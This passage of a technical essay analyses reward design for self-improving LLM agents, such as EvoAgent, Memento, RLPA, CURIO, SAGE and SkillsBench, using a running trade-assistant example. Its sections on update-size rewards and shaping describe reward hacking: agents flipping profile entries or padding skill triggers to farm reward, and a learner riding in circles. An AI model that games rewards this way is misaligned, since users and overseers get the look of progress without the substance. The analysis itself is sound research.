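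*A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the test as a chain of inequalities. If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and c₁, c₂, … are the times of the surviving changes, the agent needs

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(c₁))/(t − c₁) < (R(t) − R(c₂))/(t − c₂) < …

The agent must have earned reward faster since each change than since the one before it. It keeps the information for reversing its changes on a stack, with the latest on top. If this condition fails, the agent reverses changes from the top until the condition holds.

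Suppose the trade assistant adds the euro rule after session 20 and the false discount rule after session 40, and runs the test after session 50. The rewards are invented:

| Period | Reward | Reward per session |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 sessions | 29 | 0.58 |
| Since the euro rule (30 sessions) | 19 | 0.63 |
| Since the discount rule (10 sessions) | 5 | 0.50 |

The last rate is lower than the one above it, so the assistant removes the discount rule. The remaining comparison, 0.58 < 0.63, holds, and it keeps the euro rule.

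The reward rate since the euro rule was adopted includes everything that happened afterwards. As *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* explains, a change can therefore earn credit for later changes that it made possible. For instance, a better procedure for writing notes would get credit for the notes. The algorithm needs no discount factor and puts no limit on how late a reward may arrive.

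Whether the answer is kept depends on when the test takes place. After asking about delivery terms, the assistant has less total reward than if it hadn't asked, and it doesn't catch up until the sixth later session. A test after the third would delete the answer from the profile, although the exporter has already answered the question and only the benefits remain. In Schmidhuber's framework, the policy influences when the tests happen, so an agent could in principle learn to wait before testing.

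A harder problem is that the assistant sees only what happened after each change, not what would have happened without it. If it adopts the discount rule just before the spring building season, when orders rise anyway, it will keep the rule whether or not the rule helped. It will also discard a useful lesson learned just before a slump. SEAGym avoids this problem by testing saved snapshots, but its tests require tasks that somebody can score.

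Current products don't keep the records that the algorithm needs either. EvoAgent's undo button can restore only the previous version of each skill, and the rollback in *Memento-Skills* ignores the reward that followed a rewrite.

### When preferences fit a discounted sum

All these methods assume that one number per step, suitably added up, can represent what the user wants. Reinforcement learning researchers call this assumption the reward hypothesis. Its usual form, from Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Beechey and colleagues adopt the hypothesis for their phone agent, citing Bowling and colleagues, and choose expected discounted return as the objective.

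Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, but work out what it requires of a person's preferences. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. For the exporter, the requirements are:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the exporter prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An exporter who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
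- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same transition t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whichever histories they are.

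The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility u for each complete history. One could then define the reward at each step as the change in utility, but computing that reward could require the entire past. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five if and only if there are functions r and γ with

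u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t · h is the history h with the transition t placed before it. The reward depends only on the latest transition, and so does the discount.

The theorem determines what form a discount across sessions can take. A designer may set γ to 1 for steps within a session and to 0.99 for the step that ends it, which makes the answer about delivery terms worth 19.8. Setting γ to 0 at the end of every session makes each session a separate episode and the answer worthless. Jiang and colleagues tune γ to get the best test results, but here it follows from how the exporter values this week relative to next month.

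Real preferences can break the axioms. An exporter may be unable to rank a year with more orders against one with more free evenings, which is different from being indifferent between them. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that cannot be compared or that have no common measure.

Limits cause trouble too. Suppose the exporter wants as many orders as possible but an average of at most one complaint a month, and has three plans:

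| Plan | Orders | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 |

The exporter prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between B and C averages 5.5 orders and one complaint, which is within the limit, so the exporter prefers it to a coin toss between A and C, which averages 4 orders. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that rewards with a constraint on an average don't always fit their axioms. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each complaint, but then enough extra orders could make up for complaints over the limit.

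Risk aversion can violate the fifth axiom. An exporter who wants steady income might pursue a large order after a bad month and turn it down after a good one, so the right choice depends on how much the exporter has already earned. Adding the month's income to the state can fix this.

### A personal assistant that has to be consistent

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

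A personal assistant can face the same problem. It answers emails that its user gets from Anna Brandt and Jonas Keller, two colleagues at one firm who see each other's mail. The user is happy with first names for both or surnames for both, but not with a mixture. Assume that the form of address doesn't affect who writes next. A Markov reward can then give each form of address a value for each colleague, and the value of a policy is the sum of the parts for Brandt and Keller.

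Together, the two consistent policies use each of the four parts exactly once, and so do the two mixed policies. The two pairs therefore have equal totals, so the consistent policies can't both be better than both mixed ones. For example, a reward of 1 for each first name gives 2 for using first names throughout, 1 for either mixture and 0 for using surnames throughout.

Bowling and colleagues trace such cases to their fifth axiom. A first name is the better choice for Keller after "Dear Anna" but the worse one after "Dear Ms Brandt". But under the axiom, what came before can shrink the difference between two continuations, not reverse their order.

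Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or shows that none exists, for any finite environment that the designer knows completely.

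A task can provably have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. A single reward formula shipped to every exporter may therefore fail, even if a correct one exists for each exporter.

For the personal assistant, memory solves the problem. If the assistant saves "first names at this firm" after the first email, the state contains that note, and a reward of 1 for matching it favours consistency. Persistent state increases the range of goals that a Markov reward can express. But this reward works as intended only if the note is right. If agreement with memory had been rewarded, the trade assistant would have received reward for every needless 5% discount.

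The preferences in all these examples are the user's, not the agent's. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by defining preferences over what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. The exporter knows whether the invoice was paid and how urgently the firm needs cash, and the assistant may know neither. If the exporter's preferences satisfy the axioms, a suitable reward function exists, but the assistant can't compute the reward from its own files, so someone who can see the outcome has to send it.

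## Rewarding the size of updates

In most sessions, nobody tells the assistant how a deal turned out. EvoAgent's designers define its reward from something the software can always see, namely changes in its own files. Zhang and colleagues write it as

R(s, a, s′) = w₁ · Maturity(skill) + w₂ · Δu_profile + w₃ · Δmemory

with equal weights. Maturity describes how established a skill is, and the other two terms are the sizes of the latest changes to the profile and to long-term memory.

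Zhang and colleagues include the formula "for theoretical formulation" and state that in practice there is "no explicit numerical reward calculation", so it has never influenced the assistant's replies. But the formula is still the paper's definition of what the assistant should maximise. Another developer could easily decide to compute it, since counting updates requires no ratings or correct answers and the count is available immediately.

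The paper leaves open several details needed to compute the reward. Maturity is one of four labels and has no numerical value. The size of an update has no unit, so it could mean the number of entries changed, the number of characters changed, or the growth of the file. Equal weights mean little until these units are fixed. If memory is measured in characters and the profile in entries, one 75-character note adds as much to the reward as 75 new facts about the exporter. The examples below count each changed entry as 1 and omit the common weight, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

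### How a skill becomes "Expert"

EvoAgent's published pseudocode assigns the maturity labels as follows:

| Label | Uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | None yet | Any |
| Growing | At least 1 | Any |
| Established | At least 4 | At least 0.7 |
| Expert | At least 10 | At least 0.85 |

In the released code, the success rate stays at its starting value of 1.0, so every skill meets both success conditions and its label depends only on the number of uses. Zhang and colleagues explain that estimating the rate requires outcome signals from a company's business workflow, which are proprietary and were not released.

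The software counts a use when it loads the skill, before the agent has started the task, so a quotation skill that puts the wrong currency into ten quotations, one per session, becomes an Expert skill. The count can also include irrelevant uses, because the software looks for a skill's trigger words anywhere in the user's message, including inside other words. If the customs skill has the trigger "port", a request for a sales report can load it and raise its count. An agent that proposed skills to maximise this term would give them short, common triggers.

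The term also favours old skills over new ones. Suppose the four labels are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the assistant has a new skill written for Chilean quotations. The agent earns 1 the first time it uses this skill, but would have earned 3 with the old general one. It doesn't earn 3 with the new skill until the tenth use, however much better the new skill's quotations are.

An exporter can delete a skill that causes trouble, so a high use count, such as ten, is weak evidence that a skill is good. This depends on the exporter noticing the trouble.

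### Updates as a sign of understanding

Zhang and colleagues defend the other two terms on the grounds that larger updates are intended to reflect a deeper understanding of the user, which should make later answers more relevant. This is plausible at the beginning, when the profile is empty and almost every write adds something the assistant didn't know. An assistant that has written nothing after ten sessions has probably learned little about its user.

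The connection weakens once the assistant has recorded the basic facts. In the three sessions with the tile exporter, the assistant made five changes to the profile and memory. Two of them recorded facts, and the other three came from the mistaken discount. The mistake therefore produced three-fifths of the update reward, but the formula doesn't include the €480 it cost the exporter.

### One fact over ten sessions

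In a more extreme case, the reward departs even further from good work. Two agents each serve an exporter who quotes German buyers in euros, and each starts with an empty profile. The first agent records "euros" in the first session and never changes it. The second also records "euros" in the first session, but switches to "dollars" in the second and keeps alternating in every session after that.

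After ten sessions, the first agent has earned a profile reward of 1 and the second has earned 10. Discounting by γ = 0.9 per session narrows the gap, but the totals under EvoAgent's objective are still 0.9 and about 5.9. The second agent also finishes with the wrong currency in the profile.

Suppose each session includes one German quotation, and the chance of an order is 0.485 with the correct entry and 0.32 without it, as before. If a wrong entry does no more harm than a missing one, the first agent would get 4.85 orders on average and the second about 4.0.

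EvoAgent's write rules would block this behaviour, because the profile tool may record only what the exporter has explicitly said. But an agent could also increase its reward in ways that are harder to notice, such as rewording memory notes, or saving a guess and withdrawing it later.

Adding a reward for orders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If an order is worth 1 and each changed entry is worth w, the expected reward is 4.85 + w for the first agent and 4.025 + 10w for the second. The second agent's is higher whenever w is above about 0.09. A designer would have to keep w below that threshold, which depends on sales probabilities that nobody knows in advance.

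### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem long before LLMs. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Reaching the goal by chance takes a long time, so they also rewarded the program for making progress towards it. The program learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the part that led away.

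Extra reward that guides a learner in this way is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, for example a higher number nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

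F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving towards the goal earns reward, and moving away loses it again. Over three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

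The first part shrinks to zero if γ is below 1, the potential is bounded, and the process never ends. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy, so the shaping reward changes every policy's value by the same amount and preserves their ranking. If the process ends, the last potential remains in the sum and can change the ranking, so designers usually set the potential to zero in the final state.

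Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward that doesn't have this form may make a worse policy look best, unless it only rescales the original reward or one assumes more about the MDP. The size of an update doesn't have this form, because changing "euros" to "dollars" and back counts as two changes even though the net change is zero. If the agent were instead rewarded for growth in the length of its profile file, then with γ = 1 the total reward would depend only on the file's final length. Flipping an entry back and forth would earn nothing, but padding the file with useless text would still earn reward.

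Shaping can help the trade assistant with decisions whose benefits come later. Asking about delivery terms earned −1 at first and 0.2 in every later session, so it was worth doing at γ = 0.99 per session. From the next session onwards, the answer is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. If a designer sets the potential Φ to 20 when the profile contains the answer and to 0 otherwise, asking earns −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8 immediately. Each later session then earns 0.2 + 0.99 × 20 − 20 = 0. The whole benefit has moved to the session in which the assistant asks, so even a learner like Memento, which considers only the current step, would ask. However, the designer needs to know roughly what the answer is worth before the agent has learned it.

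Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving a learner such a shaping reward leads to the same updates as adding the potential to its initial value estimates. The potential is thus a starting guess about which states are valuable, and the goal still has to come from another reward.

### A potential with no other reward

EvoAgent's formula has no other reward. One could replace its profile term with a potential difference, where Φ is the number of correct entries in the profile, but this creates a new problem. The table compares the two agents from the currency example with a third, which records "euros" only in the tenth session. The orders in the table are based on each entry being in place before that session's quotation.

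| | Records the fact in session 1 | Changes the entry every session | Records the fact in session 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries changed in ten sessions | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Potential difference over ten sessions (γ = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Potential difference with no final session (γ = 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected orders in ten sessions | 4.85 | 4.03 | 3.37 |

Over ten sessions, the potential difference correctly ranks the first agent ahead of the one that keeps changing its profile. But because only the final profile counts, it ranks the third agent equal first, even though that agent worked without the fact for nine sessions and won the fewest orders. With no final session, all three agents tie, as would any other policy that starts from the same profile.

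When designers can measure only the agent's files, rewarding the size of updates encourages needless changes, while rewarding the net improvement either ignores everything before the last session or doesn't distinguish between policies at all. They can avoid these problems by rewarding something that matters in itself, such as orders or the profile's accuracy in each session. A reward of 1 for every session with the correct entry gives the three agents totals of 10, 5 and 1, which ranks them the same way as their sales do. But this reward requires someone to know which entry is correct.

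### Rewarding an accurate profile

Simulated users provide that knowledge. In *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a profile and had it play a user who gradually reveals the profile in conversation. A second model, Qwen-2.5-3B, talked to this user and at every turn produced a reply and its current estimate of the profile. The method, RLPA, trains the second model's weights.

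RLPA's profile reward compares the estimate P̂ with the true profile P:

R_profile = 2|P̂ ∩ P| / (|P̂| + |P|)

The vertical bars denote the number of entries, and P̂ ∩ P is the set of entries in both profiles. Suppose the tile exporter's true profile has five entries and the assistant has recorded four, three of them correct. The reward is 2 × 3/9, or about 0.67. Adding a correct entry raises it to 0.8, while adding the false discount rule lowers it to 0.6. EvoAgent's formula would give both additions the same reward. In RLPA, rewriting an entry without making it more accurate does not increase the reward, and an accurate profile receives its reward again at every turn.

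RLPA adds a second reward, for which GPT-4o-mini scores how well each reply suits the profile. Zhao and colleagues trained the model with both rewards and with each one alone to see what each contributed. The table shows the alignment score, which measures how well the replies suited the user, averaged over ten turns (higher is better).

| Training reward | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Profile and reply | 73.38 |
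| Reply only | 66.19 |
| Profile only | 45.54 |

An accurate profile helped, but a model trained only to build one didn't learn to use it well. This counts against EvoAgent's formula too, because two of its three terms measure what the assistant writes down and none measures the quality of its answers.

In a longer test, RLPA's profile score rose from 9.26 at the first turn to 52.54 at the fiftieth and was 49.07 at the seventieth. The agent had recorded nearly everything it could have known, but the score was only about 50 because the simulated user had revealed only part of its profile. Zhao and colleagues could tell this because they had written the profile. With a real exporter, nobody can easily distinguish a fact the assistant missed from one that never came up.

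Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, reward an agent for learning what type of user it is talking to. Their method, CURIO, also changes the model's weights. A separate user model uses the conversation to assign a probability to each possible user type. In one version, the agent's reward is the increase in the probability of the true type. For example, if a student learns best through stories, and a teaching agent's question raises the probability of that type from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 0.4. CURIO adds this to an ordinary reward at the end of the conversation, so the agent still has a goal besides learning about the user.

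Wan and colleagues tested CURIO on an agent that asks questions and then recommends an exercise plan. The agent recommended the right plan in 54% of conversations before reinforcement learning, in 68.5% after training with only the final reward, and in up to 87.5% with CURIO. On a teaching task, every version that rewarded accuracy about the student improved personalisation. The versions that used potential differences harmed conversation quality less than the others, and one of them improved it.

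CURIO also shows why the reward has to depend on what the user is actually like. When Wan and colleagues rewarded the agent for making the user model more certain, whether or not it was right, the agent did well with one type of student and badly with the other. It insisted on hands-on exercises even after a student had asked for stories. Turning certainty into a potential difference wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because conversations end and the final level of certainty remains in the sum of the rewards.

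Both methods depend on a simulated user whose profile or type the researchers know. If EvoAgent's software already had the exporter's true profile, it wouldn't need to build one. Developers could still use simulated exporters to compare different instructions for the reviewer before release, and would probably catch a reviewer that invents discount rules. But they couldn't test for facts they never thought to put in a profile. RLPA's alignment score fell from 73.38 to 52.74 on profiles that included kinds of information missing from its training, although it still did much better than the other training methods applied to the same model.

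### Whether more skills mean better work

Researchers can test directly whether having more skills leads to better work. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 professional tasks, such as analysing financial filings or estimating flood risk, and checked the results with fixed programs. Skills written or selected by human experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software.

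For three of those combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. The agent read each task and wrote skills for it in one session, without solving the task. The same model then tried to solve the task with those skills in a new session. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
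| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Some runs with self-written skills were missing, but if Li and colleagues counted all of them as failures, that would explain only about 1 to 3 percentage points of the loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that an earlier version of the benchmark found an average loss of only 1.3 points. The two figures come from different models and task sets, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) lists changes to the tasks that make scores from different versions hard to compare.

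Li and colleagues examined some of the attempts to find out what had gone wrong. With Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent did not mention its self-written skills in 10 of the 12 attempts they checked. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. Some skills were also wrong. In a task about a scanned object, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. In two later attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it, and the resulting mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so this case may be more a dispute about units than a plain error. Under EvoAgent's rules, each session that loaded this skill would have moved the skill closer to the Expert label, whatever the test result.

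One self-written skill did much better than the expert one, mainly because the agent had written it in the same environment as the test. The skill named the exact components to repair and listed the identifiers that the test would check, so it would be of little use on another task.

Even when experts supplied the skills, the tasks given the most material improved least. Tasks with one skill improved by 18.0 points, those with two or three by 19.0, and those with four or more by 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions improved by 0.7 points. The number and length of the skills may not be the cause, because the groups contain different tasks, although the three groups with different numbers of skills had similar success rates without them. Li and colleagues suggest that extra material adds work or gives conflicting guidance.

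SkillsBench's agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, while EvoAgent proposes them after a session. Skills based on experience may well be better, as they were in *Memento-Skills*, where the agent could compare its answers with correct ones. But the SkillsBench results show that a new skill is not necessarily an improvement.

### What a reward that nobody computes can tell a reader

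EvoAgent doesn't compute its reward, so one might read the formula as a description of what the system in effect maximises. Such a description is easy to give for any program, because every behaviour is optimal for some reward. Learning that an agent maximises some reward therefore doesn't tell a reader whether it works well. If the reward is always 0, for example, all policies have the same return, so all of them are optimal. A less trivial reward is 1 whenever an agent does exactly what the existing program would have done, and 0 otherwise. The existing program is then optimal even if it sends every quotation to the wrong buyer.

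Watching the agent doesn't identify a single reward either. Doubling all rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and so does adding a potential difference under the conditions given earlier. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by working out all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies. Observing behaviour in several tasks can rule out some candidates, because a reward that fits the behaviour in one task may not fit it in another.

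EvoAgent's reward formula is specific enough to check, and the agent's behaviour doesn't fit it. An agent that maximised this reward would edit its memory at each of the 50 steps in a session, whereas EvoAgent usually edits it only a few times or not at all. The software doesn't use the formula, so changing its three weights wouldn't affect what the agent does.

The formula shows that Zhang and colleagues saw skills in regular use and a growing record of the user as signs of progress. The write rules are better evidence of what they want from the assistant, and those rules tend to reduce the number of updates and therefore the reward. Training a model on the formula would teach it to work against the write rules.

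The software already calculates one part of the formula, the maturity label, and shows it to users as an indication of how established a skill is. An exporter deciding whether to trust the quotation skill may see it labelled "Expert", which in the released version means that the software has loaded the skill at least ten times.

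## Rewards from answer keys, tests and model judges

Most agents that have measurably improved did so by learning from tasks with a checkable answer. A program or a language model compares the agent's output with a reference answer, or runs a test on it, and the result becomes the reward. This reward is explicit, meaning that the software receives it, but somebody has to solve the task or write the test beforehand.

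### How much Memento's memory contributed

Zhou and colleagues tested Memento on research questions, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. On GAIA, success means matching a short reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. The agent learned only from the validation questions, whose answers are public, building up its memory in three passes over them. It then used that memory on the test questions, whose answers are secret.

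In June 2025 Memento led the GAIA leaderboard on the validation questions with 87.88%, and it scored 79.40% on the test questions. The validation score counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the same pair of models scored 70.91%. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Memento scored 24.4%, just below GPT-5's 25.3%. These scores are now dated, but the experiments also measured how much the memory contributed. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on a set of factual questions that the agent went through five times.

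| | First pass | Fifth pass |
|---|---|---|
| No case memory | 78.65 | 84.47 |
| Retrieves the most similar cases | 79.84 | 84.85 |
| Retrieves the cases with the highest learned value | 80.46 | 85.44 |

Accuracy rose by five to six points in every row, including the one without case memory, so the memory can't have caused most of the rise. Accuracy with the memory was at most 1.8 points higher than without it on the first pass, and at most 1.0 higher on the fifth. Learning which cases to retrieve added about 0.6 points compared with retrieving them by simple similarity.

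A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the memory helps. The agent collected cases from four sets of questions and used them on three other sets, where they raised its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

### Memento-Skills on GAIA and HLE

*Memento-Skills* uses a judge that relies on the correct answers, so its agent could learn from this judge in deployment only if someone supplied those answers. The paper nevertheless says that the agent improves its skills "from deployment experience alone".

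The experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash, and the agent could retry a training question after a wrong answer. The table gives accuracies in percent. The comparison system in the fifth row retrieves and uses skills but never rewrites them or creates new ones after a failure.

| | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 788 |
| Test questions | 65 | 342 |
| Training accuracy, first round | 65.1 | 30.8 |
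| Training accuracy, last round | 91.6 | 54.5 |
| Test accuracy without skill rewriting | 52.3 | 17.9 |
| Test accuracy, full system | 66.0 | 38.7 |
| Skills before training | 5 | 5 |
| Skills after training | 41 | 235 |

The training accuracies overstate what the agent learned, because it was retrying questions it had already got wrong. The model that rewrites the skills also reads the judge's reasons, which might reveal part of the answer. On HLE, most of the improvement came in the first of three further rounds. By the end, the agent correctly answered 66.7% of the training questions in the humanities, 60.7% in biology and 42.1% in engineering.

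The test accuracies are better evidence, since the agent had not seen those questions. On HLE the full system answered about 71 more questions correctly than the comparison system. On GAIA the difference was only about nine questions, and it is hard to explain. During the test, the agent never used most of the skills it had improved in training, because no test question was similar enough. Perhaps a few skills helped a great deal, or the agent wrote useful new ones during the test, as its algorithm allows when no skill fits. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since the test had only 65 questions.

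Skills transferred better on HLE, whose questions fall into eight subjects, than on GAIA. A skill the agent had refined on one biology question often worked on another. A tile exporter's quotations probably resemble each other more than GAIA's questions do, so a trade assistant might also be able to reuse skills if it had a substitute for the answer key.

### Which skill gets the credit

An answer key produces one number for a whole task, even though the agent may have used several skills and notes. Suppose the trade assistant loads the quotation skill, reads the euro note and the discount note, and wins the order. The reward is 1, but it doesn't show which of the three helped.

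The simplest method is to record each skill's success rate. *Memento-Skills* starts every skill at 0.5 and then divides its successes by its uses. The success rate is misleading when skills are used on tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the assistant wins 8 out of 10 orders using a skill for regular customers, and would have won 8 without it. Using a skill for new markets, it wins 3 out of 10, and would otherwise have won 1. Only the second skill helps, but its success rate is just 0.3. If the threshold were 0.5, the algorithm would stop repairing this skill and write another.

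The system's other method uses a language model to attribute each failure to one skill. This can reveal details that a success rate misses, such as the step where the currency went wrong. But the model has to select a single skill even when two skills conflict or the fault lies in a general tip. The system also counts the failure against the skill that the router chose, but repairs the skill that the model selected. If these differ, the failure doesn't change the repaired skill's success rate.

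Memento's learned values average over many tasks, so a case that was present in one success but didn't contribute to it should eventually lose the credit. Giving one shared reward to all the cases the planner sees at once (four worked best) slows this down. So does always picking the cases with the highest values, because a useful case whose early uses happened to fail may never be picked again.

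Tang and colleagues assign credit to individual steps in MSCE, their system for turning memories into skills. The last step receives the final reward R, and each earlier step receives

Vₜ = αₜR + (1 − αₜ)γVₜ₊₁

A language model sets the weight αₜ, between 0 and 1, by rating the agent's comment on the step. Concrete, well-supported comments get high weights. Suppose the assistant looks up the price list (α = 0.8), opens the packaging notes by mistake (α = 0) and sends a quotation that wins the order. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the three steps receive rewards of 0.96, 0.90 and 1, so the mistake receives almost as much as the useful step before it.

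MSCE partly corrects for this by comparing steps that used a procedure with steps that didn't. Tang and colleagues call the result a heuristic, not an estimate of causal effect, because the two groups of steps may come from different kinds of task. A sound estimate would require randomly choosing whether to use the procedure on similar tasks, which takes a long time with one user. In the earlier example, the euro note raised the chance of an order from 0.32 to 0.485. The assistant would need about 135 quotations with the note and 135 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Collecting them would take 90 weeks at three quotations a week.

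Tang and colleagues also compared MSCE with Memento and with an agent that had no memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks each solved on the first attempt.

| | No memory | Memento | MSCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 12.3 | 13.9 | 26.2 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 30.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 38.5 | 38.5 | 53.9 |
| Code implementation | 51.3 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
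| Knowledge work | 44.8 | 46.6 | 53.5 |

Memento's gains are modest here, except in code implementation. MSCE did better throughout, but it differs from Memento in so many ways that the table can't show how much its method of assigning credit contributed.

### Rewarding a skill when a later task uses it

A skill is worth writing if it helps with later tasks, and a reward can depend on that directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a training method that uses such a reward. SAGE changes the model's weights, but the agent also writes skills as short programs and keeps them for later tasks.

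SAGE trains on pairs of similar tasks from AppWorld, whose tests check whether each task succeeded. Let r¹ and r² be the test results, from 0 to 1, and let U equal 1 if the agent uses a skill from the first task in the second, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

R¹ = r¹ + 1[r¹ = 1] · 1[r² = 1] · U

R² = r² + 1[r² = 1] · U

Each term in square brackets equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If both tasks succeed and the second uses a skill from the first, each task earns a reward of 2. If the second task fails, the skill earns no bonus. Unlike EvoAgent's formula, which rewards changes to the profile and memory even if the agent never uses them, SAGE's gives no bonus for a skill that the next task doesn't use. But U measures only whether the agent used the skill, so an unnecessary but harmless skill earns as much as one that made the second task possible.

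The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B on new tasks. AppWorld's tasks come in groups of three similar tasks, and the second column shows the percentage of groups in which the agent solved all three. GRPO is a standard training method that compares several attempts at the same task.

| | Tasks solved (%) | Whole groups solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without skills | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 |
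| SAGE without the reuse bonus | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 |
| SAGE | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty skill library | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 |

The bonus added 5.3 percentage points to the share of groups in which the agent solved all three tasks. Emptying the skill library after training hardly changed the share of individual tasks solved, so most of that ability is in the model's weights. The stored skills mainly helped the agent solve whole groups and finish in fewer steps.

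SAGE's model first learned to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave it an advantage over GRPO, but Wang and colleagues report that SAGE still did better when GRPO's model got the same initial training. The results are less informative about agents with fixed weights. Before any training, the Qwen model solved 30.7% of tasks with its own skills and 34.7% without them.

In these tests, the software also knew which tasks belonged together. The agent still solved 60.1% of whole groups when it had to find skills by comparing the wording of requests, and 56.0% when it compared the request with the skills themselves. A trade assistant would have to search this way for every new enquiry.

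### Whether improvements carry over to new tasks

An agent can raise its reward on the tasks it practises without getting better at others. Zheng and colleagues tested for this in SEAGym with AHE, ACE and a third method, TF-GRPO, which draws lessons from groups of attempts at the same task. All three used the same underlying model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method solved before and after learning.

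| | Validation (35 tasks) | New tasks, same sources (55) | New tasks, other subjects (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 40.0 → 57.1 | 40.0 → 49.1 | 22.5 → 28.8 |
| ACE | 37.1 → 40.0 | 30.9 → 34.5 | 22.5 → 25.0 |
| TF-GRPO | 31.4 → 48.6 | 30.9 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 23.8 |

AHE and TF-GRPO each gained 17.1 points on validation, but TF-GRPO did slightly worse than before on other subjects. Zheng and colleagues used the validation scores to choose which saved version to report, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

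Many of the differences are small. ACE gained one task in the first column and two in each of the others. In four runs of AHE, the agent solved between 37.1% and 42.9% of the validation tasks before it had learned anything, a range of two tasks, so ACE's gains and TF-GRPO's loss could be chance. Of the three, ACE is the closest to a trade assistant that may change only its notes and skills.

Learning also undid some earlier successes. By the end of training, AHE had gained 13 of its 80 practice tasks and lost 4, raising its total from 34 to 43. One pass earlier, it had solved only 6 because an edit had broken the way the software assembled messages. In a run that practised only on HLE questions, the agent solved 47.3% of new HLE tasks after three passes but none at the end.

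Improvements may not carry over to a different model either. Files that AHE had developed with DeepSeek's model raised a GLM model's success on new tasks by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. Files developed with GPT-5.4 lowered the GLM model's success by 7.3 points. If a provider replaces the model behind the trade assistant, the exporter's refined skills may need testing again.

*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests for learning by measuring how many tokens an agent uses. Each agent did the same task three times and then two variants of it, for instance with a different search target. An agent that has learned a procedure should need fewer tokens. The table gives average token use in thousands for 12 easy tasks, along with the overall success rate. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 except Codex, which used GPT-5.5.

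| | First time | Third time | First variant | Second variant | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0 |
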